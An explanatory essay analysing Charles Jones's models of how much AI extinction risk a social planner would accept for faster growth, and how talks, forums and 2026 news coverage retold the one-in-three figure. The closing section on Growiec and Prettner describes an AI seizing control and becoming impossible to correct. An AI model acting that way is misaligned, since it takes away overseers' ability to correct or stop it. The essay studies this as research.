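If AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner breaks even when the probability of survival, 1 − δ, is one half, so the cutoff is a 50 percent risk of extinction. Jones's September 2023 draft used a more concrete version, in which a million births a year sustain a population of 100 million at a mortality rate of 1 percent and 200 million at 0.5 percent. The cutoff there was also close to 50 percent.

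The example shows that a cutoff can be large even if population growth does not keep accelerating. The world has more people at any one time only because the same people live longer. Someone who cared only about herself and valued every year of her life equally would also accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death to live 200 years instead of 100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a 2026 paper about a related trade between extinction risk and longer lives.

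But without the growing population, the cutoff falls from 91 to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure also depends on treating a person's 180th year as being as valuable as her 30th. The forum summary describes a version of the second model that separates how people discount their own later years from how society discounts later generations. In one example, where utility has a ceiling and people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year, an AI that doubles life expectancy and makes everyone infinitely rich is worth a risk of up to 25 percent. The same medical advance can therefore justify a risk of 25, 50 or 91 percent, depending on how the planner counts the extra years.

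harsimony tries other ways of valuing population. Jones's version gives 30 percent on the post's settings, and 52 percent if AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If the value of population rises only with its logarithm, the cutoff is 36 percent, and if it flattens out faster than that, 8 percent. The 36 percent is doubtful, because the post sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so everyone alive today counts for nothing, and the planner has little to lose. The 8 percent uses today's actual population, and it is close to Jones's 7.1 percent for a singularity with γ = 2 and no mortality gains. That makes sense, since a planner who sees almost no value in extra people is left with the gain in consumption.

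The post also points out that a rule for a single gamble can be disastrous if society keeps applying it. A society that took five gambles, each with a 29 percent risk of extinction, would have an 18 percent chance of surviving them all.

### What Jones left out

Jones acknowledges omitting safety spending, delay and the feeling that extinction is worse than the same individual risk of death. Including any one of them would change these cutoffs.

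Spending on safety reduces the risk from AI, which makes that risk more likely to fall below a given cutoff. It only slightly lowers the cutoff for adopting AI rather than never having it, because its cost reduces the benefits. But if society could make AI safer first, it should accept less risk from adopting AI as it is. Jones examined how much to spend in a separate paper in March 2025.

Waiting works in a similar way. Suppose that a ten-year delay would halve the one-time risk, and that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year in the meantime. Both the delay and the halving are invented for illustration. With 10 percent growth after adoption and no mortality gains, Jones's equations give these limits:

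| γ | Highest risk for adopting now, if the alternative is never | Highest risk for adopting now, if society can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 11% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The option to wait changes the choice most for the planner with nearly logarithmic utility. That planner would take a 35 percent risk to avoid losing the benefits of AI forever, but a ten-year delay loses only a small part of them. Waiting can also make AI worth adopting. With γ = 2, a planner in Jones's model would refuse AI at a 6 percent risk but adopt it ten years later at 3 percent. Jones was more direct about delay in the September draft than in the November version, writing that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen "even beyond the cutoffs here", depending on how well the safety work pays off.

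Treating extinction as worse than the sum of individual deaths would lower every cutoff, and we can use Jones's framework to calculate by how much. Suppose the planner counts extinction as the loss of the lives themselves plus an extra loss equal to all the wellbeing people would have had without AI. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If mortality is also halved, it falls from 29 to 17 percent. Longer lives would still offset each person's risk of dying from AI, but would no longer fully make up for the risk that everyone dies together.

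## How talks, university publicity and forum writers told the result, 2023 to 2025

In the introduction to *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones writes that he is not trying to give an exact answer, because it would depend on numbers nobody can measure precisely. His sentence with the one-in-three figure begins "With log utility" and describes models, which he calls "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". Between 2023 and 2025, Jones and others retold the figure in talks, university publicity, a newsletter, blogs and forums. They differed in how many of the five conditions they kept and in whether they described a planner, "people" or "you" as taking the gamble.

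### Jones's own talks

Markus' Academy published a short but fairly careful written summary of Jones's Princeton lecture of 26 May 2023. It names log utility, says that a "social planner" makes the decision, and compares the 55-fold gain to the growth of the last 2,000 years. It also explains that the planner should not use AI at all if the risk is too high.

The summary leaves out the growth rate and the annual risk, but a numerate reader can work out both. Growing 55-fold in 40 years means consumption grows about 10 percent a year, and a one-third chance of extinction over 40 years is about 1 percent a year. The summary does not show that Jones had left out safety spending and delay, although the host's introduction mentioned the debate about slowing AI down.

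By 2025, Jones had reduced the result to a single slide. He showed it to economists in August. He used it again in October in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Hoover Institution, and in a talk with the same title to the board of the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who handle companies' relations with government.

On the preceding slide, Jones poses what he calls the Oppenheimer question, after the physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He asks whether society should develop AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but has a small, one-time chance of killing everyone. The next slide begins "Log utility: Willing to take a 33% risk!" Below that, Jones gives the most important qualification, which is that if people are more cautious, with γ of 2 or 3, the "risk cutoff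 plummets to 2% or less".

The 33 percent comes from Jones's first model, but the Oppenheimer question describes his second, where the cutoff is 35 percent for nearly logarithmic utility. Mixing up the two models hardly misleads anyone about the size of the risk, but it leaves out the result that a planner with log utility would refuse AI if the annual risk were 2 percent.

Jones also changed the lower figures. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he gave 2 percent for γ = 2 and 0.5 percent for γ = 3. For the same values, the 2023 working paper has 4 and 2 percent in the first model, and 4.9 and 1.9 percent in the second. He may have recalculated them, but he did not explain the difference in the talk. The new figures are roughly a quarter to a half of the old ones, which makes the cautious planner look more cautious and strengthens the contrast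 with log utility.

Jones presented all this as a case for caution. In San Francisco, he said that nobody should want to take these risks if they can be avoided, and he proposed much more spending on safety and a tax on AI chips. He suggested setting the tax at ten times the price of the chips, because buyers already pay so much that a 10 percent tax would probably do nothing. These measures are alternatives to accepting the risk, but he did not tell his listeners that the 33 percent figure assumes a planner who has no alternatives.

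### The Stanford article

The most detailed account for general readers is Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, which Stanford's business school published on 29 May 2024. Gilson cites log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk. He adds that if the annual risk doubles, the best choice under log utility is never to run AI. He also repeats Jones's caution that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where Jones is a senior fellow, published a nearly identical reprint under the same title.

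The article mentions log utility but does not explain how much the result depends on it. According to Gilson, people with a lower tolerance for risk "would accept slower growth in exchange for reduced risk", which sounds like a modest adjustment. But in Jones's table, moving from log utility to γ = 2 reduces the total risk from 33 to 4 percent.

Two of Jones's quotes in the article also need qualifying. He says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true for a cautious planner with γ = 2, whose cutoff rises only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent when consumption becomes infinite. But for the nearly logarithmic planner, whose willingness to gamble is the article's main subject, the cutoff rises from 35 to 93 percent. Jones also says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4% to 25% or even more". In the second model, it rises from 4.9 to 29.0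 percent with γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3. His 4 percent seems to come from the first model, which has no mortality gains.

Below the 33 percent on the 2025 slides, Jones added in brackets, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" The article helps explain this remark. Jones had told Gilson that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so may take gambles the average person would not. In his first model, founders with log utility would run AI for far longer than a public with γ = 2 would want. Readers of the slide could take the remark as a reason to find 33 percent realistic, but in the article Jones was worried about whose preferences will decide how much risk to take. The slides contain no evidence on how risk-averse entrepreneurs are.

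### Can a planner's choice be reported as what people would accept?

Gilson writes that, according to Jones's calculation, "people would accept" a considerable risk of AI wiping out humanity within 40 years. In the next paragraph, Jones says more specifically that "people with log preferences in the simple model" would take the one-in-three gamble.

Jones's sentence is accurate. Everyone in his first model is identical, faces the same odds and gets the same gain, so the planner's best choice is also what each person would choose. It is reasonable to say that these imaginary people are willing to take the risk. Gilson also reasonably calls the assumption of log utility common, since economists often use it.

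Gilson's own sentence makes a claim about real people that the model cannot support. To show that people would accept the gamble, someone would have to ask them or show that log utility describes how they value a 55-fold gain in consumption. Jones did neither, and the evidence on γ that he reviewed for *Life and Growth* tended to count against log utility.

Real people would also disagree, because under log utility poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones. Their gains would differ too. A person whose consumption only doubled would accept a risk of about 10 percent at most, even with log utility and average consumption today. If most of the 55-fold gain went to a small group, many people would face a one-in-three chance of death for a benefit they didn't consider worth the risk.

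In San Francisco, Jones said that on the standard model, which assumes log utility, "you're willing to take a one in three chance" of killing everyone. He said there was no way he would take that chance, and that the result had taught him "I'm not log utility at all".

His reaction is good evidence that "people would accept" is too broad, but it does not show which γ he has. He might value a year of life at more than the model's 6 years of consumption. At 8.25 years, the log-utility cutoff for the one-time gamble falls to 30 percent, so a person with log utility would refuse a one-in-three risk. He might also object to gambling with other people's lives, an objection the model does not include.

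A reporter could avoid the problem by writing that people "would accept a one-in-three risk if their wellbeing kept rising by the same amount with every doubling of income". With the added clause, readers can see which assumption to question.

### A newsletter without the utility assumption

Mark van Rijmenam, a technology speaker and consultant, briefly summarised the Stanford article for his subscribers in *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*. He repeats its figures of 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk over 40 years, with a 50-fold increase in income. He then writes that Jones's models "suggest people might accept a one-in-three chance of AI-induced apocalypse" in return for that increase.

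Van Rijmenam leaves out the assumption of log utility, the reversal when the annual risk doubles, and the caution that the results are not predictions or recommendations. The numbers he keeps are correct, and readers can see from them how large the potential gain is. But without the utility assumption, the one-in-three figure looks like a general finding about people. Changing "would" to "might" makes the claim more tentative but does not explain what the answer depends on. He does link to the full article, where readers could find out.

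### Writers who worked through the model

Some bloggers and forum writers went back to the paper and worked through its equations. The earliest was himaginary (2023), whose post *AIジレンマ* ("AI Dilemma") appeared on a Japanese economics blog on 9 November 2023. The post quotes the four main points of Jones's introduction in English and translates them, so readers can see that the figure assumes log utility. The translation gets one word wrong, describing the models as "unrelated" to the danger of extinction instead of "unconcerned" about it.

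himaginary then explains why the planner stops after a 55-fold increase in consumption under log utility but after only a 57 percent increase with γ = 2. In both cases, a year of life has become worth 10 years of consumption. The post does not explain that this target of 10 depends on the annual risk. A reader of the post would understand why γ matters but not how much depends on the made-up 1 percent. The post does mention that Jones left out investment in safety.

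harsimony's LessWrong post of 4 March 2024 never mentions the one-in-three figure, because it skips the first model and assumes that γ is above 1. harsimony says that measured values of γ are around 1.5, and that log utility leads to very risky bets in finance. Investors with log utility would follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of their money to stake on a favourable bet, and harsimony says that even stock traders consider its stakes too variable.

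harsimony compares the post's four cutoffs, which range from 8 to 52 percent, with a list of public forecasts of the risk from AI, which by the post's count have a median of 25 percent, and asks whether most of the models would therefore approve of going ahead. Comparing a cutoff with a forecast is the right way to use one. But the three cutoffs above 25 percent depend on AI lengthening lives or increasing the population. With γ = 2 and no such gains, Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption is 7.1 percent, and a planner who believed the median forecast would refuse. The post also confuses cutoffs with forecasts in a footnote, which describes the lowest acceptable chance of survival as "essentially 1-p(doom)".

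The post also omits a condition from one of Jones's results. It credits him with finding that societies with lower discount rates take on more risk from AI, but he found this only for an AI that also reduces mortality. In harsimony's own formula, which makes utility logarithmic in population, a lower discount rate raises the required chance of survival, so a society with a lower rate should take less risk.

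The LessWrong copy drew no comments, but a reader on harsimony's own blog, who said they discounted the future less than most people, wrote that the result could affect their beliefs and actions. They found the equations tricky to follow and asked for an intuitive explanation. They also objected to the assumption of infinite growth. They expected growth to be very fast at first, then slow as civilisation ran out of reachable space, and eventually turn negative, though they doubted that this would change the outcome much.

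The fullest retelling from these years is *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which Tom Houlden posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 April 2024. He explains near the start that by "it is optimal to" he means optimal for a social planner with a particular discount rate, which avoids the ambiguity in "people would accept". He also covers all five conditions and warns against applying the numbers to real decisions. But he attributes the value of a year of life to surveys, when Jones derived it by dividing a $10 million value of life by 40 years.

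Houlden's extensions show how far the answer moves when the model changes. One of them adds population growth to Jones's first model. If the population grows by a fraction n in each year that AI runs, society should run AI until

v(c*) = g/(δ − n).

The planner counts each additional person as making up for a person lost to extinction, so population growth cancels part of the risk. The post gives this rule but doesn't apply it to the one-in-three case. With log utility and Jones's other numbers, population growth of half a percent a year would halve the effective risk, and the planner would run AI for 140 years instead of 40. The true risk would still be 1 percent a year, so the total chance of extinction over those 140 years would be 75 percent.

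Houlden also considered a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth. He calculated that the pause could raise welfare by up to 3.27 percent. It helped only if extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the planner discounted the future at a low rate or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise it did harm by delaying the gains, and he discusses losses of around 0.4 percent. An automated summary added under the post a day later listed the three conditions as though any one of them might be enough.

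In August 2025, Houlden corrected his error about the best length of pause, but the earlier version of his post had already spread. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into machine-read audio, had released it in April 2024.

### What each retelling kept

The table lists the accounts that include Jones's first model or the 33 percent figure in date order, with the undated newsletter after the article it summarises. It omits harsimony's post because that post uses only the second model.

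| Retelling | Log utility | 10% growth | 1% annual risk | Life-year worth 6 | No safety spending or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus’ Academy, May 2023 | Yes | As a 55-fold gain in 40 years | Not stated | No | No |
| himaginary, November 2023 | Yes | As a 55-fold gain | No | Yes | Safety spending only |
| Houlden, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gilson, May 2024 | Named, but not its effect | Yes | Yes | No | Says reducing risk is valuable |
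| van Rijmenam, undated | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jones, talks and slides, 2025 | Yes, with figures for γ = 2 and 3 | Yes | Replaced by a one-time risk | No | Argues for safety spending |

The condition writers left out most often was the value of a year of life. Leaving it out matters less than leaving out log utility. The value of a year of life also takes more explaining, because readers first have to accept that economists put a price on life.

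### Little use by people who want faster AI

Economics blogs seem to have rarely mentioned the figure before 2026. himaginary's post is an exception, and podcasts and policy papers may contain others. SIEPR publicised New York Times coverage of Jones in *An economist asked, how much should we spend to avoid the A.I. apocalypse?*, but the coverage was about his later research on safety spending.

There is also no clear example from these years of anyone using the one-in-three figure to argue that AI companies should press ahead. In a footnote, harsimony wrote that "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development) could make a similar argument from the second model's cutoffs if they were more reasonable. Anyone using the one-in-three figure this way would need a forecast below 33 percent, and would also have to defend log utility and explain why society should not wait for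 a safer AI.

The reader who asked about discount rates called the analysis sound and wrote that the selfish part of their moral thinking was now "slightly more okay with AI risk". But they noted that their own p(doom), about 60 percent, was still above the cutoff.

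## The press and advocates in June 2026, after Jones joined Anthropic

The one-in-three figure became news in June 2026, about two and a half years after the working paper, because Jones announced that he would take leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute from 30 June. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. *Anthropic Co-Founder* (Gillespie 2026), an interview with Jack Clark, who heads the institute, describes it as a new forum on the philosophical, political and practical problems that AI raises.

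Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for limits on AI, linked Jones's new job to the paper in a post on X (Miotti, 2026). The post was public by 25 June, when a site that ranks posts with a language model listed it. By 27 June, the Financial Times had published an article about Jones's research. PlayGround.ru, a Russian video games site, picked up the story under the headline *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance 'optimal' for the sake of superintelligent AI"). By 29 June, Info San Pedro, an Argentine news site, had also published a report citing the Financial Times.

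On 1 July the Ukrainian site Focus.ua published a Russian-language report, *"Приемлемая" 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33 percent probability of human extinction"), which credits an article in Futurism, a technology news outlet. Searches did not find the original Financial Times and Futurism articles, so their contents are known here only through the outlets that cited them. The later reports do not show whether Miotti's post prompted the newspaper coverage.

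### One sentence, four versions

Miotti introduced Jones as an economist who would be joining Anthropic, then quoted one full sentence from the working paper without comment. Jones writes that "with log utility it is optimal to take a 1 in 3 chance" that humanity dies out, in exchange for a two-thirds chance that people become 55 times as rich.

The quotation is accurate and keeps the assumption that matters most. It begins with "In other words" because Jones was restating his previous sentence, which reminds readers that the risk is 1 percent a year for 40 years and calculates a 67 percent chance of survival. Miotti left out that sentence, so his post doesn't give the annual risk. The post also omits the two results that would have changed most readers' impression of the paper: the planner never uses AI if the annual risk is 2 percent, and the total risk falls to 4 percent if γ is 2.

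Focus.ua translated both of Jones's sentences, including the log utility, the 1 percent annual risk, the 40 years and the 55-fold gain, so it gave more of the calculation than Miotti did. But it then wrote that "Johnson", as it called him there, considers a 33 percent chance of humanity's death acceptable because AI may bring an economic boom. Jones had calculated what a planner with certain preferences would do, and Focus.ua reported it as his own opinion. It also described him as famous for extremely controversial statements, without giving another example.

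The Argentine site Info San Pedro opened with the same sentence from the paper, but began the quotation at "it is optimal". This dropped the words "with log utility" and made a conditional statement unconditional. Either the Financial Times or Info San Pedro may have made the cut. Further down, however, the site described the paper as a theoretical exercise meant to quantify a dilemma, not a prediction or a warning about an inevitable future. It also gave the paper's title, year and publisher.

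That explanation prevents the most serious misunderstanding, that Jones thinks AI has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. But it omits that the 33 percent figure depends on an assumption about human wellbeing, so readers could conclude that any economist who did this exercise properly would get the same result.

Both reports also make the 40 years look like a fact about AI. Info San Pedro describes a scenario in which AI creates a 1 percent annual risk for 40 years, and says Jones drew his conclusion from those figures. Jones did assume the 1 percent, but the 40 years are the log-utility planner's choice, and a planner with γ = 2 would stop after four and a half years. Focus.ua gives the same impression because it quotes Jones's sentence about the 40 years without the earlier calculation that produced the figure.

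The mistake matters because it hides that society chooses how long to use AI in the model. If the 40 years were fixed, society could only accept the whole gamble or refuse it. By Jones's equations, a planner with γ = 2 would refuse, since that planner would accept at most about a 14 percent risk for a 55-fold gain. So even readers who misunderstood the 40 years would have needed to know about log utility to see why anyone would accept.

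PlayGround.ru's headline gives no number or assumption and does not mention higher living standards. It presents superintelligent AI itself as the reward for risking extinction, as though Jones valued the technology for its own sake. It also calls him an Anthropic economist, although he had not yet started the job and had written the sentence in 2023 as a Stanford professor. A reader could easily think Anthropic's economist had just announced it. Focus.ua says only that he wrote the paper "not so long ago".

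| Version | Log utility | 1% annual risk | Size of the gain | Results of 0 and 4% | How it presents the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, by 25 June | In the quotation | No | 55-fold | No | Quotation without comment |
| PlayGround.ru headline, by 27 June | No | No | No | No | As a risk Jones called "optimal" |
| Info San Pedro, by 29 June | No | Yes | 55-fold | No | As a theoretical exercise |
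| Focus.ua, 1 July | In the quotation | Yes | 55-fold | No | As a risk Jones finds acceptable |

### What "with log utility" tells a lay reader

Miotti and Focus.ua both kept the phrase "with log utility". An economist would know at once what to question, but most other people would not. To them the phrase sounds like the name of a method, and people tend to assume that an expert has picked the right method. They would have come away with much the same impression if Jones had written "with quadratic smoothing", which means nothing here.

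The term "logarithmic utility" is even harder to understand in translation. The Russian word for utility, *полезность*, is also the everyday word for usefulness, so Focus.ua told its readers that the gamble is optimal "with logarithmic usefulness".

Readers need to know that log utility is an assumption about people, and how much it raises the acceptable risk. A writer could say, without using the term, that the one-in-three figure holds if every doubling of income improves people's lives equally, but falls to about 4 percent if each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

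That version lets readers judge whether going from $1 million a year to $2 million would improve their lives as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Many would say no, and would then know that the one-in-three figure doesn't apply to people like them.

The word "optimal" is also misleading. In everyday speech, an optimal amount of something is the amount one would like to have, so "optimal risk" sounds as if Jones wants some chance of extinction. In the model, the planner accepts the risk only because it comes with the best available choice, and would always prefer less of it. Focus.ua's "acceptable" avoids that confusion and would have been fair if the site had applied it to the planner.

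### What the hire could show about Anthropic

Miotti did not state an argument, but putting the quotation straight after the news about Jones's job invites readers to connect the two. Focus.ua connected them explicitly, writing that however dubious Jones's view looks, he will fit in perfectly at Anthropic because the company uses public worry about AI to claim moral superiority over its competitors. It added that unnamed experts think this worry exaggerates what AI can do and makes the company look important.

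This argument confuses a forecast of risk with a tolerance for it. A company that exaggerated the danger of AI would publish high forecasts. The only forecast in Jones's paper is a 1 percent annual risk that he made up, and a high tolerance for risk doesn't make AI look powerful. Focus.ua could be right about Anthropic's motives, but the paper isn't evidence that it is.

Critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on leaving anything out. Jones's method weighs the risk of human extinction against the benefits of AI, and a planner makes the choice for the people who would bear the risk. With every condition restored and a cautious γ of 2, the planner still accepts a 4 percent chance that everyone dies to make people 57 percent richer, and a far larger chance if AI also lengthens lives. Someone who thinks no company or government has the right to make that trade would not be reassured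 that the figure is 4 percent instead of 33. They could also reasonably worry when a company that builds the technology hires an economist known for calculating such trades.

Anthropic's hiring of Jones is little evidence of how much risk either would accept. None of the June reports gives evidence of why the company wanted him. Jones had called the one-in-three result "surprising" in the Stanford article that SIEPR reprinted, and had said in San Francisco that he would not take the gamble himself. His slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025 show some concern about Anthropic's products. He gives the example of someone using Claude or a future GPT model to design a virus ten times as lethal as Covid, with symptoms that take three weeks to appear. He also names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the experts who have warned about large risks.

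Info San Pedro gave a milder reading of the hire. It was struck that a company known for its concern about AI risk had recruited Jones, and cited the Financial Times's view that he is markedly optimistic about AI. But it thought he would fit in with Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. Amodei's view seems closer to Jones's published work, since his models produce an interesting answer only when the benefit and the danger are both very large.

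Focus.ua also quoted a social media commenter who wrote that poker players can rely on the mathematics, because good bets pay off in the long run even if they lose today, but that human extinction calls for more care. This is a natural reaction to the one-in-three figure, and it is right that later bets can't make up for extinction.

But Jones's planner is much more cautious than a poker player who cares only about average winnings. If that player treated death as having no chips, they would accept up to a 98 percent risk of it for a 55-fold gain. Under log utility, the limit is 40 percent. The method also doesn't rely on losses evening out over many rounds. Economists usually defend expected utility as a rule for making consistent choices, including choices a person makes only once. The commenter could still reject that rule for a gamble on this scale, as many others would.

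Searches found no public reply to the June coverage from Jones or Anthropic, and no defence of the paper by another economist. Info San Pedro's explanation that the work is a theoretical exercise is the closest these reports come to a defence. Someone may have replied on social media or in an interview, but the only statement from Jones in the coverage was a sentence he had written in 2023.

### Forecasts from AI companies in September 2026

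Ten weeks later, the press again reported percentages for human extinction, this time as forecasts. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly supported him. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger said that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within the next decade and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported a follow-up in which he said that present models pose little risk and that he is worried about superintelligence.

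His number was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it alongside estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and as much as 20 percent from Elon Musk. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton calls 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate". Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer to a question specifically about people losing control of advanced AI was 10 percent.

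These forecasts do not all describe the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use p(doom) for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly". Jones's models include only extinction. In his framework, a collapse that left survivors would be a smaller loss than extinction, so a planner would accept a higher chance of it.

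Axios pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before takeoff. It is right to compare a forecast with the risk people tolerate, but that depends on what they get in return. For a passenger who values a flight at $500 more than staying at home, and her life at $10 million, the flight justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. This is why a 10 percent risk would appall passengers. Showing that it is too high for AI would also require an estimate of how large AI's benefits could be.

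Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* came closest to bringing the two subjects together. The day after Hubinger's post, Anthropic released an economic model of how AI might affect growth and jobs by the end of the decade. In its most extreme scenario, the economy is 50 percent larger than today and nearly 30 percent of workers are unemployed. Gizmodo mocked the company for leaving out the outcome in which everyone dies, whereas critics in June had attacked an economist for including extinction in a growth model.

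To include extinction, the model would have needed a calculation like Jones's. Suppose that AI immediately and permanently made everyone's consumption 50 percent higher than today, and that without AI it would stay at today's level. This assumption favors AI, since the extreme scenario also has mass unemployment. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be 6.3 percent under log utility and 5.3 percent with γ = 2. Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 percent is above both, so even the planner with log utility, who accepts high risks in Jones's table, would refuse a gain of this size.

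### Why one in three is not a safety limit

Someone who remembered the June headlines could have compared Hubinger's 10 percent with Jones's 33 percent and concluded that the danger was well within the limit. CBS News, Gizmodo and Axios did not make this comparison or mention Jones in their reports, and no example is known elsewhere, though some may exist on social media. The comparison is still tempting enough to check against Jones's equations.

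Hubinger's forecast covers a decade, while Jones's 33 percent is the total over 40 years of use. If the danger were spread evenly, 10 percent in a decade would be about 1.05 percent a year. That happens to be very close to the annual risk that Jones made up, although neither number is evidence for the other. Other forecasts for a decade of AI use can be converted in the same way and put into Jones's first model, with his 10 percent growth and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption:

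| Forecast for a decade of use | Annual risk | Years of AI, log utility | Total risk, log utility | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 135 | 50% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 35 | 31% | 4.2% |
| 15% | 1.63% | 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2.23% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.88% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner with log utility would never use AI if the forecast risk were above about 15.4 percent per decade, because the expected harm from even the first year would exceed the benefit. At a forecast of 20 percent per decade, this planner would therefore reject AI, while someone who treated Jones's 33 percent as a safety limit would go ahead. At 5 percent per decade, the same planner would keep using AI until the total risk reached 50 percent, well above 33 percent.

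Hubinger did not say how far above 10 percent his estimate is. The log-utility planner would run AI for decades if he meant 11 percent, but would never run it if he meant 16 percent. With γ = 2, the planner would either stop after a few years or not start.

The risk may also not be spread evenly over time. If most of the danger comes from building superintelligence for the first time, the choice is closer to a single gamble, which Jones's second model describes better than his first. If AI brings 10 percent growth and does not lengthen lives, a 10 percent risk is acceptable in that model under nearly logarithmic utility, where the cutoff is 35 percent, but not with γ = 2, where the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Planners with these two utility functions would therefore choose differently even if they agreed on the forecast.

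Both models also assume that society cannot wait for a safer AI. Hubinger's complaint was that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, which suggests that more research might lower the risk. If a ten-year delay would halve the risk, as in the earlier example, the nearly logarithmic planner would adopt AI now only if the risk were below 11 percent, rather than 35 percent. A forecast of more than 10 percent is then around the limit, even for a planner that willing to take risks.

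### Reading a tolerance into a forecast

Journalists more often made a different mistake by treating an executive's forecast as the amount of risk he was happy to take. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described Amodei as apparently unconcerned by a one-in-four chance of disaster, since he still thinks AI is worth investing in. The mistake is understandable, because someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and carries on may seem willing to accept that much risk.

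In March, Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, asked why anyone would build something that they thought had a 25 percent, or even a 5 percent, chance of wiping out their species. The two reasons he could think of were that someone else will build it anyway and that it might make the builders immortal. Smith's feeling that even 5 percent is too high is close to the result for Jones's planner with γ = 2, whose cutoff for faster growth alone is 4.9 percent. The hope of a longer life raises that cutoff to 29 percent if mortality halves.

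If rivals would build AI anyway, a company's forecast of extinction risk is almost no evidence of how much risk it tolerates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 25 percent if the company keeps building AI and 24 percent if it quits and its rivals carry on. By staying, the company accepts one additional percentage point of risk. If the risk without the company would instead be 27 percent, staying lowers the risk by two points, and even someone who tolerated no extra risk could work there.

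When he resigned, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. He thought this had led them to gamble with other people's lives. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson calls the company's reasoning circular and impossible to disprove. She quotes its argument that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. She asks why an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be safer if it started at Anthropic.

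Her question is the right one to ask of a company that gives this defence, because the defence works only if the company reduces the risk. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the number without Anthropic would be 24 or 27. Jones's paper supports neither side, because the planner in his model controls all the world's AI and can end the danger by switching it off.

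## Two models that counsel caution: Growiec and Prettner, and Jones on safety spending

In Jones's model, the planner can end the danger at any time by switching AI off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies a world in which nobody can switch off transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Jakub Growiec teaches at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner at the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

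Growiec and Prettner expect such an AI to take over. People may hand it their decisions to save money and keep up with competitors, or it may seize control because control helps it reach its goals. Growiec and Prettner treat the takeover as permanent either way. They think very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

They describe the future as a series of steps, each with its own probability. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), and its goals conflict with human survival (p₃). If its goals are good at first, people may still be unable to correct them later (p₄). Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if people can correct it. One that is not corrigible might keep pursuing growth, for example, after people discovered that growth was ruining the climate. Extinction can follow from bad goals at the start or from good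 goals that go wrong, so

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner use such numbers only as illustrations. They mainly ask how high the risk could be before a planner should refuse the AI.

### Four limits

The planner adds up utility over all future years, counting later years for less and weighting each year by the chance that humanity is still alive:

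W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt.

Here ρ is the discount rate, M(t) is the probability of surviving to year t, and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. The utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

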